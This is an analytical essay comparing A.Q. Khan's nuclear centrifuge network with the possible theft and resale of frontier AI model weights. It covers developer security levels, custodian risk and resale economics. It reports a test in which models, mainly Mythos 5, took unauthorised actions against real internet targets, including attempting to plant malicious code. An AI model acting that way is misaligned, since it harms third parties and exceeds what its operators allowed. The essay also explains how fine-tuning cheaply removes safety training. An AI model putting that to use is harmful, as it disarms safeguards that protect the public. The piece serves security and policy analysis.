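Libya lacked this capacity, as one of its officials recognised when he turned Khan down in 1984. Braut-Hegghammer (2016) writes in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* that Libya's programme failed "over and over again" for three decades. According to the Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics*, she compared it with Iraq's using archives and interviews with scientists and decision makers from both countries.

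Her explanation is that dictators who rule weak states through personal control tend to lack institutions that can run a nuclear programme, even with a lot of foreign help. Iraq complicates this, because Saddam Hussein was also a personal dictator and she thinks he would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if he had not invaded Kuwait. The type of ruler therefore doesn't fully explain the difference between the two programmes. Iraq had a much larger trained workforce than Libya, which may explain more of it.

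The unopened crates are only limited evidence of incompetence, because L-2 parts had been arriving in bulk for only a year and there was little point in unpacking casings for machines that had no rotors. The older L-1 centrifuges are a fairer test, since 20 of them had arrived complete in 1997. Libya told the IAEA that it had assembled a cascade of nine, then packed the equipment away in 2002 for security reasons. Assembling nine machines in about five years was a poor result, even allowing for the need for secrecy.

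Albright and Hinderstein's estimate that Libya could have had its big plant in four or five years rested partly on the help it expected from the network, which was supposed to deliver a plant ready to run and had offered continuing technical support with assembly and operation. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related* also treats the technical data and training that a Swiss family gave Libya as critical to the programme. But none of the known courses taught Libyans to assemble or run a centrifuge. Four or five years seems optimistic for 10,000 machines in a country that would have had to call its suppliers whenever something broke.

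The United States and Britain dismantled Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2004 under IAEA oversight. The country later planned civilian nuclear power, but NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview* reports that the plans stayed at the research and development stage.

### Iran

Iran had better engineers and a stronger state, but it too made slow progress at first. It acquired its first P-1 drawings in 1987, and by its own account had only three researchers working on centrifuges until 1993. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* attributes the slow progress partly to the designs, describing the first ones as incomplete and those of the mid-1990s as fuller. But the IAEA found that the two sets of P-1 drawings appeared to be identical. If the agency is right, Iran progressed slowly mainly because it put little effort into centrifuges.

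The components Iran received in the mid-1990s were disappointing. The Christian Science Monitor reported Albright's opinion that the P-1 was not a particularly good centrifuge, and many of the parts were second-hand. By February 2003 inspectors could see a cascade at Natanz. Iran then suspended enrichment for much of the next three years while it negotiated with European governments. In April 2006 it announced that it had produced reactor-grade uranium, about nineteen years after it received the first drawings.

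After that Iran moved much faster. By the middle of the 2010s it had nearly 20,000 centrifuges, most of them IR-1s, its own version of the P-1. The 500 sets of components from Khan's network would have been less than 3% of the total. Iran's engineers also came to understand the P-2 well enough to develop new models from the drawings. They replaced the steel rotor, which the network's workshops had been unable to make, with a carbon-fibre one.

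### North Korea

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, expected to see at most a few small cascades when he visited North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex in November 2010. From an observation window, he looked down on two long halls full of centrifuges, a sight he calls "stunning" in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010). His hosts told him that there were 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, and that construction had begun in April 2009 and finished a few days before his visit.

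The chief process engineer denied that the centrifuges were P-1s and, when pressed, said the rotors were made of an alloy containing iron. Hecker concluded that they were most likely P-2s. The engineer gave the plant's capacity as 8,000 SWU a year, or 4 SWU per machine, a believable figure for a P-2. Hecker calculated that the plant could make up to 40 kilograms of HEU a year if the North Koreans rearranged the cascades. At 25 kilograms per bomb, that is enough for three bombs every two years.

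Hecker could not confirm that the centrifuges were running, and noted that it usually takes much longer to get so many into full operation. North Korea may have practised elsewhere first. He worried about a second plant because nobody outside the country had detected this one, even though it stood in the middle of a site under close satellite surveillance.

The North Koreans insisted they had made every component themselves and modelled the machines on those at Almelo and a Japanese plant. Hecker got no concrete answers when he asked how they made the rotors and bearings. He cites research by Albright and a colleague, Paul Brannan, showing that North Korean specialists trained at KRL and that the country bought equipment through Chinese companies. Hecker believed the enrichment programme had started in the 1970s or 1980s but had not accelerated until the dealings with Khan in the 1990s.

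### Whether they could have managed without Khan

The table sets the buyers beside Pakistan. The dates do not measure exactly the same thing, because governments chose what to announce and when.

| Country | First centrifuge designs from Khan | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1975 | Kahuta fully operational in 1984 | 9 years |
| North Korea | Late 1990s | Hall of 2,000 machines by November 2010 | Little more than a decade |
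| Iran | 1987 | Reactor-grade uranium in April 2006 | 19 years |
| Libya | By early 1991 | No working plant when it gave up in December 2003 | Never finished |

Albright and Hinderstein wrote in 2005 that without the network Iran would probably not have been able to enrich uranium with centrifuges at all. This is hard to reconcile with Kemp's argument, which draws partly on once-secret American and British government studies, that nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge unaided. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he thinks it is "misguided" to believe that most countries' ability to develop nuclear arms depends on what they can import. MIT News' *3 Questions* reports his finding that existing non-proliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes.

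If Kemp is right, Khan mostly saved his customers time, and export controls can only reduce the time saved. But some of his evidence is weaker than it sounds. In an earlier article, quoted in *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), he counts at least twenty countries that have "built or acquired" the technology, but a country that acquired centrifuges from Khan might not have been able to build them alone. Libya fits his argument particularly badly, since it employed a foreign expert for years to develop a centrifuge and never got one that worked. North Korea also fits badly if Hecker is right that its own effort had gone slowly for a decade or two before Khan became involved.

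Iran's record partly supports both sides. Iran began searching the technical literature in 1985 but is not known to have produced a centrifuge before it went to the network, and the machine it finally ran in large numbers was a copy of Khan's P-1. This supports Albright and Hinderstein. But if a lack of drawings had been Iran's main obstacle, it should have been enriching uranium by the mid-1990s. Its engineers solved many problems by trial and error, as with the gloves, and later made thousands of machines and redesigned the P-2. Engineers who could do that could probably have developed a simple centrifuge from published work, given enough time and support. Iraq used a 1960 report by Zippe, though it also had plenty of help from foreign companies.

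Defective components must have cost Iran time, so the purchases helped less than the list of goods suggests. But Iran kept going back to the sellers with complaints and questions, which it is unlikely to have done if it could easily have made the parts itself. If the unproven shipment of around 1997 took place, one obvious purpose would have been to replace faulty parts. Iran would then still have been relying on the network ten years after its first purchase.

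Albright and Hinderstein's claim therefore looks too strong for Iran, although it would be about right for Libya. Kemp's argument is about what a country could do if it kept trying, while Albright and Hinderstein's claim is about what Iran would have done. Iran put so little effort into centrifuges at first, even with drawings, that it might well have given up or waited much longer without the drawings. The network probably saved Iran years, but there is no good way to estimate how many.

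Even a limited delay from controls can matter a lot. Libya gave up seeking nuclear weapons before it had a working plant, and a faster programme might have produced a bomb first. Kemp recommends that governments pay more attention to why states want the bomb. Addressing those motives takes years of diplomacy, so it may depend on the delay that controls provide.

### What military strikes could remove

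Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021, and by mid-June 2025 the IAEA estimated that it had about 440 kilograms at that level. Israel and then the United States bombed its main nuclear sites that month. The strikes wrecked much of the equipment at Natanz, badly damaged the underground plant at Fordow, and killed a number of senior scientists. But they could not erase copies of the drawings or what the surviving engineers knew. Inspectors also lost track of the 60% material and still could not account for it in November 2025. By the usual formula, enriching it to 90% would take only about 2 SWU per kilogram of product if the waste were left at 20%, compared with 193 SWU per kilogram starting from natural uranium. A small hidden plant could enrich the stock, which would yield roughly 250 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs.

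North Korea tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017. Its state media published pictures of Kim Jong Un touring centrifuge halls in September 2024 and January 2025. The IAEA has since reported signs of enrichment at Kangson, near Pyongyang, as well as at Yongbyon, which supports Hecker's worry about a second plant. An attacker would have to find every site, and North Korea could build replacements if it still had its engineers and access to the special materials.

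### Which help mattered most

The designs had the most lasting effect. Iran's main centrifuge and its later models descend from drawings that Khan's network supplied, and North Korea's machines appear to come from the P-2. A buyer could also reuse the drawings after everything else it had bought was worn out or lost. But their value depended on the people who received them, as Iran's slow progress in the years after 1987 shows.

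Advice was probably the next most important factor. Pakistan had Khan, and North Korea sent people to train at his laboratory. Both built large plants in roughly half the time Iran took. Iran got answers at occasional meetings with middlemen, and Libya got courses in using machine tools. Four countries are too few to prove that advice made the difference, particularly since North Korea may have had a long head start, but the pattern fits what MacKenzie and Spinardi found about bombs.

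Engineers could take a sample machine apart to check a drawing and measure what the drawing left out. After the first few, additional used machines were less useful, especially if they were in poor condition.

Lists of suppliers helped a buyer get started, as they had helped Pakistan in 1976. They became less useful as governments exposed the companies on them and as a buyer learned to make its own parts. But Hecker thought that only a lack of special materials and equipment, such as the steel for P-2 rotors, might stop North Korea from building more centrifuges. A supplier willing to sell those items could still be more useful than another set of drawings.

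Ordinary components made the least difference, although they were a large part of what Libya paid for. Iran eventually made far more of them than it had bought. Libya had thousands of casings but could not use them because it had no rotors to put in them.

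## What a buyer of stolen AI weights would get, compared with centrifuges

Of everything Khan sold, the drawings lasted longest and were the easiest to copy. Model weights are just as easy to copy, but anyone who loads them onto suitable computers has a working AI model, while engineers who buy a centrifuge drawing still have to build the machine.

### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

The theft of AI weights may still be hypothetical. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025, according to their *International AI Safety Report*, a research survey written with expert advice from more than 30 countries.

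No confirmed case seems to have come to light since, although outsiders have broken into the companies that hold the weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into the internal messaging system of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's model to break into OpenAI in September 2026. Neither the hacker nor the researchers are known to have reached the weights.

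That April, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, and for about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights. The contractors could send the model questions only until Anthropic closed the route, whereas a thief with the weights could have kept using it.

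The nearest precedent for a theft of AI weights is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in early 2023. Meta sent the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Because Meta had shared the weights widely, the leak shows little about how hard it would be to steal weights that a company keeps to itself.

The lack of a confirmed theft of AI weights is only mildly reassuring. FDO still had all its drawings after Khan copied them, and a company whose weights were copied would also find nothing missing. A state that had stolen weights would want to keep quiet about it.

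### How well developers protect their weights

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed the usual scale for measuring this protection in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute. Each of its five security levels corresponds to the strongest attacker that a developer could expect to keep out:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional criminals looking for easy targets
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
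- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state agencies
- SL5: those agencies' top-priority operations

The report covers 38 kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes attackers at the top level as having "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art".

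On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the security reviews, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below Rand's security level 3 (SL-3). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Faisal (2026) gives the fullest retelling, in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, and adds that Reuters could not independently verify the story.

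Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, since outside assessors could miss some of a company's defences, though they could also miss some of its weaknesses.

The objection is weak because Anthropic had conceded the main point in August. Its risk report said its current protections were not meant to cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers using new chains of "zero-day" flaws, which are unknown to the software's makers. It added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. Anthropic has defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Khan was in much the same position when FDO gave him 16 days with the German designs.

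Anthropic has controls that FDO lacked. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists ten, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The published report blacks out caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders cannot tell how well they work.

The company also expects the problem to get harder. It keeps adding data centres run by different providers, some less secure than others, and attackers are getting better AI tools faster than defenders are improving. It is also closing off other ways to access its models' abilities, which makes theft more attractive.

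Better protection could slow down the AI companies' research. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Urenco's Dutch partner faced a similar choice in 1974 and put speed ahead of secrecy.

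It is therefore reasonable to assume a theft could happen. Nobody can estimate its probability well from public evidence, but a capable state that made theft a priority would be attacking companies that say they are not ready for such an attack.

### The two goods side by side

The table compares what Khan's network sold with a stolen set of weights of about a terabyte, a size worked out below.

| Property | Centrifuges | Model weights |
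|---|---|---|
| Making another copy | About 100 different components for each P-2, from workshops in several countries | A few hours of copying, at almost no cost |
| Size | 200 tons for the piping of 1,000 machines | One pocket-sized drive |
| Detection in transit | Customs officers can open a crate, though they may not recognise the parts | An encrypted file looks like any other encrypted file |
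| What the seller keeps | The drawings, but not the machines | Everything |
| What else the buyer needs | Uranium gas, thousands of machines and people who can run them | AI chips, electricity and a few engineers |
| Ageing | Designs from the 1970s still useful 40 years later | A lead over free models that may last only months |
| Taking it back | Possible for machines, but not for digital designs | Nobody could confirm that the last copy was gone |

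The biggest difference for the seller would be the low cost of copying. Khan could sell each surplus centrifuge only once, and the Libyan order required workshops and middlemen whose paperwork later helped investigators. A seller of weights would need no workshops or middlemen, and supplying a tenth customer would cost no more than supplying the first.

A terabyte would fill about 1,400 of the CDs on which Khan's partners stored centrifuge designs. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours, and a strict limit on outgoing traffic could stretch that to days or weeks. Such a limit gives the developer a real chance of noticing the original theft, but the limit would not hinder a later resale unless the state that stole the weights put similar limits on its own staff.

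Stolen weights can lose their value sooner than centrifuge designs. Iran was still relying on a 1970s centrifuge design in the mid-2010s. In spring 2026, Anthropic was keeping Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. By September, the company was reporting that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download, had comparable abilities and weak safeguards (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). A buyer who had paid a high price for Mythos Preview in April would have had an advantage for perhaps five months.

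The stolen model would not have got any worse in that time, though, so if it could help with some dangerous task in April, it could still do so years later. Its age would matter most to a buyer who wants to stay ahead of a rival or attack software whose makers keep patching it, and much less to one with a fixed aim that the model is already good enough to serve.

### The hardware a buyer would need

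Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their models, so a calculation has to start from an open-weight one. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. Better open-weight models have appeared since, but its round numbers make the arithmetic easy. It has about a trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights, and stores each in about one byte:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes

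To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the memory of AI chips, which companies usually install eight to a server. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and its successor, the H200, has 141:

8 × 80 = 640 gigabytes, so the weights need two H100 servers

8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes, so they just fit on one H200 server

The second set-up leaves only 128 gigabytes for the text the model is processing. For long documents, Moonshot recommended at least 16 H200s, or two servers. Renting 16 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost $1,152 a day, or about $420,000 a year. By comparison, Libya paid Khan's network roughly $100 million for a plant that never ran.

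An operator can save memory by storing the model's weights less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. Moonshot published a later version of Kimi K2 that takes up only about 600 gigabytes. But a frontier model could be much larger. If it were five times the size of Kimi K2, the buyer would need about five H200 servers just to hold it, and more for long tasks.

Two servers are enough for a small group of users, but some of the more worrying uses involve thousands of copies of a model working at once. These uses do not need thousands of sets of servers, because one set can run many tasks at once from a single loaded copy of the weights. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, disclosed that it used an average of about 227 eight-chip servers to serve its models to the public over one day in February 2025. Those servers produced 168 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models write),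 or about 8,600 a second per server.

At that rate, 10,000 copies writing 20 tokens a second each would need about 23 servers. That is close to a best case, because DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good at running models efficiently, its models are smaller than Kimi K2, and long tasks take more memory than short chats. The true figure could easily be several times higher, which would mean hundreds of chips or more than a thousand. A government could probably get that many, but a criminal gang that might manage two servers would struggle with a hundred.

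### What is missing from the file

Weights are useless without software that feeds text through them in the right order. Free programs such as vLLM and SGLang already do this for many open-weight designs on ordinary AI servers. Many of the tools that let a model browse the web, write files or run code as an agent are also free. A closed model may take extra work to run, because its developer does not publish its internal layout and may have written its own code for a different make of chip.

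The first thief would have to solve those problems, but a later buyer might not. By the time someone in the state that stole the weights offered them for sale, colleagues would probably have got the model running, and the seller could include their software and notes. These instructions could be far more complete than Khan's centrifuge manuals, since most of them would be code.

The buyer would not receive the knowledge needed to make the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's expertise, whereas weights are a single digital object. Someone can still give away parts of the knowledge in a short conversation. The buyer would also get no new versions and no help from the developer when something broke.

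A buyer of stolen weights could adapt the model to new tasks by training it further, much as Iran improved on the P-2 centrifuge. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. But building a clearly better successor would take much of the research ability and computing power of a frontier company, and a buyer with those would have less need for stolen weights.

A lack of skill held Libya back, but it probably wouldn't hold back a buyer of stolen weights for long. Libya needed people who could make and run precise machines, and hardly anyone outside a few national programmes had done so. Many engineers around the world now run open-weight models as part of their ordinary jobs, and a buyer could hire a few of them without explaining where the weights came from. A buyer with the chips and a working set of instructions should be able to start running the model within days or weeks.

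The difficulty may instead reappear when the buyer tries to use the model. A model can do much of the work of hacking or writing propaganda itself, because both happen on computers. Making a biological weapon still requires a laboratory and practical skill, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's findings about tacit knowledge apply there much as they do to bombs. A model can explain a procedure and suggest why it went wrong, which is more than a manual can do, but its user has to develop the hands-on skill through practice.

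A buyer of stolen AI weights would need chips to run them, much as Libya needed uranium gas for its centrifuges and never had enough. Chips would be easier to get than the gas was, because companies all over the world buy and rent them for harmless reasons.

### Why the safeguards would not last

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and that training is part of the weights. They also run protections against misuse on their own servers, such as classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers), identity checks and records of what customers do. In a 2025 report on its "ASL-3" protections, Anthropic treated preventing misuse and preventing theft as separate standards, but the server-side protections can't stop someone who has stolen the weights from misusing the model.

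A stolen weights file would not include the protections that run on the developer's servers, such as classifiers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader classifiers and is available to the public, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5's.

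Anthropic has also left its classifiers off by accident. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 133 million exchanges by its outside contractors ran without the classifiers that block questions about biological weapons. A single setting had turned off both the classifiers and the records of what they would have caught. A later review of the transcripts that Anthropic had kept found no evidence of worrying misuse, but a buyer of stolen weights, unlike the contractors, might be seeking a biological weapon.

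Tests of models with their cyber safeguards switched off give some idea of what a buyer would have. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave several models a hacking exercise with access to the live internet. In 10 of 122 runs, models took unauthorised action against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that Mythos 5 ran without its cyber safeguards for the test.

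Nobody had told the models to attack those targets, so a buyer might also have trouble controlling what they bought. This gives a careful buyer more reason to hesitate than a careless one.

The system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the two models, says that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That is good evidence about customers who use a model through Anthropic's servers, but not about a thief, who would not need to break safeguards that stayed on those servers.

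A stolen model would at first still refuse what it was trained to refuse. Developers train a model to refuse by showing it many examples and adjusting its parameters to make refusals more likely. This mostly changes when the model uses its knowledge and removes little of the knowledge itself. Anyone with the weights can adjust the same parameters again, using examples in which the model complies. This takes far fewer examples than the original training because it only has to change when the model uses knowledge it already has.

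Experiments have confirmed this. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own service for customising models, which gave them less control than a thief with the weights would have.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Security Priorities* that a thief could strip the safeguards from the weights and redistribute the unrestricted model. Only one person in the chain would need to know how to remove them. Bengio and colleagues think stolen weights would carry the same risks as open-weight models, possibly without any of the precautions a developer takes before publishing a model. For example, leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo afterwards, but a company that relies on its servers has less reason to do it than one that plans to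 publish its weights.

### Where the comparison fails

Stolen weights are in some ways more dangerous than the comparison with centrifuges suggests, because a buyer could use the model on the first day. The owner of a centrifuge plant still has to find uranium, run the machines for months and build a bomb. At each stage somebody might notice, or the owner might fail or lose interest, as Libya did.

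Centrifuges and their origin were also hard to hide after delivery. Inspectors traced uranium dust on Iran's machines back to Pakistan, and a country with no reactors to fuel would struggle to explain a hall full of centrifuges. A copied file would carry no such trace unless the developer had hidden a mark in it, and a room with two AI servers would look like any other small data centre.

In other ways the comparison makes weights look more dangerous than they are. A given number of centrifuges can produce a known amount of bomb material in a year, and a state with enough of that material can make a weapon that destroys a city. No similar calculation exists for model weights. Much of what a frontier model does is ordinary office work and programming, and its most harmful uses depend on what the buyer wants and how well prepared the victims are.

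Anyone with a credit card can also lawfully use a frontier model for most purposes, whereas no company would have rented Libya a few thousand centrifuges to make weapon-grade uranium. A buyer of stolen weights is therefore mainly paying to avoid the developer's safeguards, identity checks and records.

A rival developer can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything, by training its own model on that model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic considers distillation a serious attack at about 10,000 transcripts. If developers get better at preventing it, as Anthropic is trying to, stolen weights will be worth more.

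## Who could sell stolen weights from inside a state, and who would buy

Khan took centrifuge designs from Europe, used them in a laboratory that Pakistan gave him, and later sold them. A resale of stolen AI weights would follow a similar course. A state steals the weights of a frontier model for its own use and gives them to the engineers and operators who will run it. One of them secretly sells a copy to a buyer who could never have broken into the developer's systems and whom the state would never have chosen to arm.

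The argument depends on every one of these steps. Theft is plausible, since the leading developers do not expect to stop a determined state. But a state might guard stolen weights better than Pakistan guarded its centrifuges, and buyers might already have something cheaper that works nearly as well.

### Why a thief state would have to share the file

A state that has stolen a frontier model's weights must load them onto servers, write any missing software, keep the machines running and perhaps train the model further to benefit from the theft. The intelligence officers who stole the weights probably could not do all of this, so they would bring in engineers from elsewhere.

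Most people who used the model would not need the weights file. An analyst who sends the model questions from a terminal can't copy the weights, just as an ordinary ChatGPT customer can't. A cautious state could run everything from one building, and perhaps 20 or 30 people would ever have access to the weights.

That arrangement would not suit every purpose. An army might want a copy on its own closed network, and one spy agency might not want another to see its questions. A government that wanted to help its own AI companies would have to let them study the weights or build on them. Each new site adds administrators and backup copies.

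Some states also rely on private firms for secret work. DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* describes leaked internal papers from a Chinese security company whose main clients were police bureaus, defence research institutes and probably the Ministry of State Security. There is no public evidence that China has stolen a frontier model's weights. If a state with such contractors stole weights, people outside the government would probably handle them, and the leak shows that contractors cannot always protect even their own secrets.

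A state that stole the weights might also give them to an ally, as Pakistan shared centrifuge technology with China. That would spread the model too, but it would be government policy, and the government would at least choose who received it.

### How the risk grows with the number of custodians

Suppose that 200 people have access to the weights and that each has a 0.1% chance of selling a copy in a given year. Both figures are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured either. Each person then has a 99.9% chance of not selling. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them sells is:

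1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18, or about 18% a year

Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Custodians | 0.01% each per year | 0.1% each per year | 1% each per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 200 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |

When the risk of a sale is small, it is roughly the number of custodians multiplied by the chance that each one sells, so a state can halve it by halving either number. The risk also grows roughly in proportion to time while it is small. If each of 200 custodians has a 0.1% chance per year of selling the weights, the chance of at least one sale is about 8% over five months and 63% over five years.

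In practice, some custodians would be more likely to sell than others. One person with a 20% chance of selling and 199 with none would create about the same risk as 200 people with a 0.1% chance each. Khan was closer to the first case, since he ran a laboratory whose guards reported to him and whose accounts nobody audited for twenty years. A state that left its most trusted custodian out of the count would badly misjudge its risk.

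The custodians would not decide independently either, because they would share an employer and a country. If the government stopped paying its engineers or looked likely to fall, many might consider selling at the same time. But some would-be sellers would never find a buyer, and the police would catch others before they could sell. If only one in four completed a sale, the 18% would fall to about 5%.

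### Whether anyone would take the risk

The best-documented recent seller of digital weapons is Peter Williams, an Australian who was a general manager at an American defence contractor. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, he used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight components of hacking tools between about 2022 and 2025. The company made them only for the US government and select allies. Williams sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertised itself as a reseller to customers including the Russian government.

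In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and his employer's loss at $35 million. He had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, watches and jewellery.

On the day of the sentence, the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian broker Operation Zero for acquiring eight such tools. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026) names Williams's employer as Trenchant, part of the defence company L3Harris, and reports the Treasury's finding that the broker had resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user". The broker also offered rewards for ways of breaking into American software, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. Khan had relied on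 old business partners to find customers, but Williams could sell to a company that advertised for such goods.

The Williams case shows that a senior, trusted employee may sell secret software to a hostile country's broker and keep doing so for three years. It is weaker evidence about people who guard stolen weights for the state that stole them. Each of the two charges against Williams carried at most ten years in prison, whereas an engineer who sold a harsher government's most secret file might expect execution.

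Some evidence suggests that people sell state data even where punishment is severe. The American security company SpyCloud studies Chinese-language criminal markets, where anyone can pay to look up a person's private records. SpyCloud's *What’s Inside the Massive Chinese Data Leak* describes services in which corrupt insiders at security agencies, police forces, banks and technology firms fetch more sensitive records for a higher price. SpyCloud's researchers told The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 1.11.25* (2025) that Chinese data criminals rely unusually heavily on insiders for lasting access. Mind Matters (2025) puts the value of such data at $2,700 to $9,700 a day, though it is unclear how many sellers earn that much.

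Selling a database look-up is a much smaller crime than copying a model. An official who searches a database all day can hide one extra search among hundreds of legitimate ones, and losing one citizen's address does not hurt the state much. Many people who would sell an address would never dare to sell a weapon. The look-up trade shows that fear does not stop everybody, but we cannot use it to estimate what share of custodians would sell weights.

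A hacking kit called Coruna shows how widely a state's digital tools can spread. It contains 23 exploits, pieces of code that use software flaws, and can break into iPhones running iOS versions released between 2019 and 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the kit to three users in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it against selected targets. By summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it on Ukrainians, and by the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency.

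The security company iVerify judges in its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) that a state, very likely the United States, almost certainly built the kit, and that somebody leaked or stole it before it was resold. Two former employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*. Nobody has shown that Williams sold it. Google's researchers could not work out how the kit had moved from one user to the next, although they thought its movement suggested an active market in "second hand" exploits.

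Coruna is close to the final step of the argument, since criminals ended up with a tool they probably could not have built. The kit came with extensive notes in fluent English, so later users did not have to work it out again. They could also profit from an old kit. In January 2024, almost two years before the fake websites appeared, Apple fixed one of the main flaws it exploited, but the criminals could still rob people who had not updated their phones.

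### Why a copied file is hard to sell

A custodian with a copy of the weights would still have to persuade somebody to pay for it. *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) traces two difficulties in selling information back at least to the economist Kenneth Arrow. A seller can hardly prove the information's value without revealing it, and a buyer can resell it.

It is particularly hard to prove that stolen weights are genuine. A fragment of the file will not run, and to most people it looks like any other list of numbers. The seller could let the buyer question the model instead, but a swindler could secretly pass the questions to an ordinary paid account. If the model answered forbidden questions, the buyer would know that the seller had some unrestricted model, but it might be a freely available one with its safeguards removed. The buyer could be reasonably sure only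 after running the whole file, and by then the seller would already have handed everything over.

Both sides would also have to worry about the police, much as Iraq feared a sting when Khan's intermediary approached it in 1990. The contracts in the Williams case suggest a partial solution. The broker promised Williams money for each initial sale and periodic payments for support. Because the broker could have stopped paying if the tools had not worked, Williams had a reason to deliver working ones and answer questions about them.

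The resale problem is harder to avoid. Ali and colleagues work through a market with one seller and two buyers, each of whom values the information at 1. Traders meet at random in pairs and split whatever they gain by dealing now instead of later. If buyers cannot resell, each pays the seller ½. If they can, the first buyer becomes a competing source for the second. Neither source wants to lose the sale to the other, while the remaining buyer can afford to wait. Their formula for the second buyer's price simplifies to:

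price = 1 ÷ (2 + m)

Here m is how often each pair of traders meets, divided by how fast delay reduces the value of a deal. If m is 100, the price is about 0.01. Both buyers can foresee this and would prefer to buy second. Neither will pay much to buy first, so the original seller may earn almost nothing.

The seller can do better by choosing one buyer and refusing to deal with anyone else until that buyer has paid. The chosen buyer has no other source to wait for, so pays about ½. The price still collapses afterwards, so the seller can do this only once.

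The price would probably collapse less completely in a criminal market, where traders meet rarely and a frontier model loses its lead quickly. Suppose each pair of traders meets about once a month and the model loses a fifth of its remaining value every month, which roughly fits a lead of five months. Then m is 5, and the second buyer pays about 0.14. That is much less than ½, but it still makes resale worthwhile for somebody who already has the file.

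Ali and colleagues also find a way for the seller to keep most of the money. The seller first sells worthless tokens to all but one of the buyers, and releases the information only after every token is sold. Buyers pay for tokens because a token holder can wait and get the information almost free, while the buyer without one must pay the high first price. This scheme would be hard to arrange among criminals who are hiding from one another and have no reason to believe what the seller says about who has paid.

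A custodian might find it simpler to keep the weights and sell the model's answers, as the Chinese insiders do with their databases. Customers could not resell a model they had never received, and they could test it cheaply before paying more. But the custodian would have to keep running the model for them, probably on state-owned machines, and each session would add to the risk that a colleague would notice.

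Buyers can resell copies of the weights, so the custodian who makes the first sale takes nearly all the risk and may get only one good payment. This makes the first sale less attractive. Resale also makes later sales more dangerous, because once several people hold copies, someone with very little money may be able to get one. Any holder could also post the file online for free, as somebody did with Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023, and then anyone could download it.

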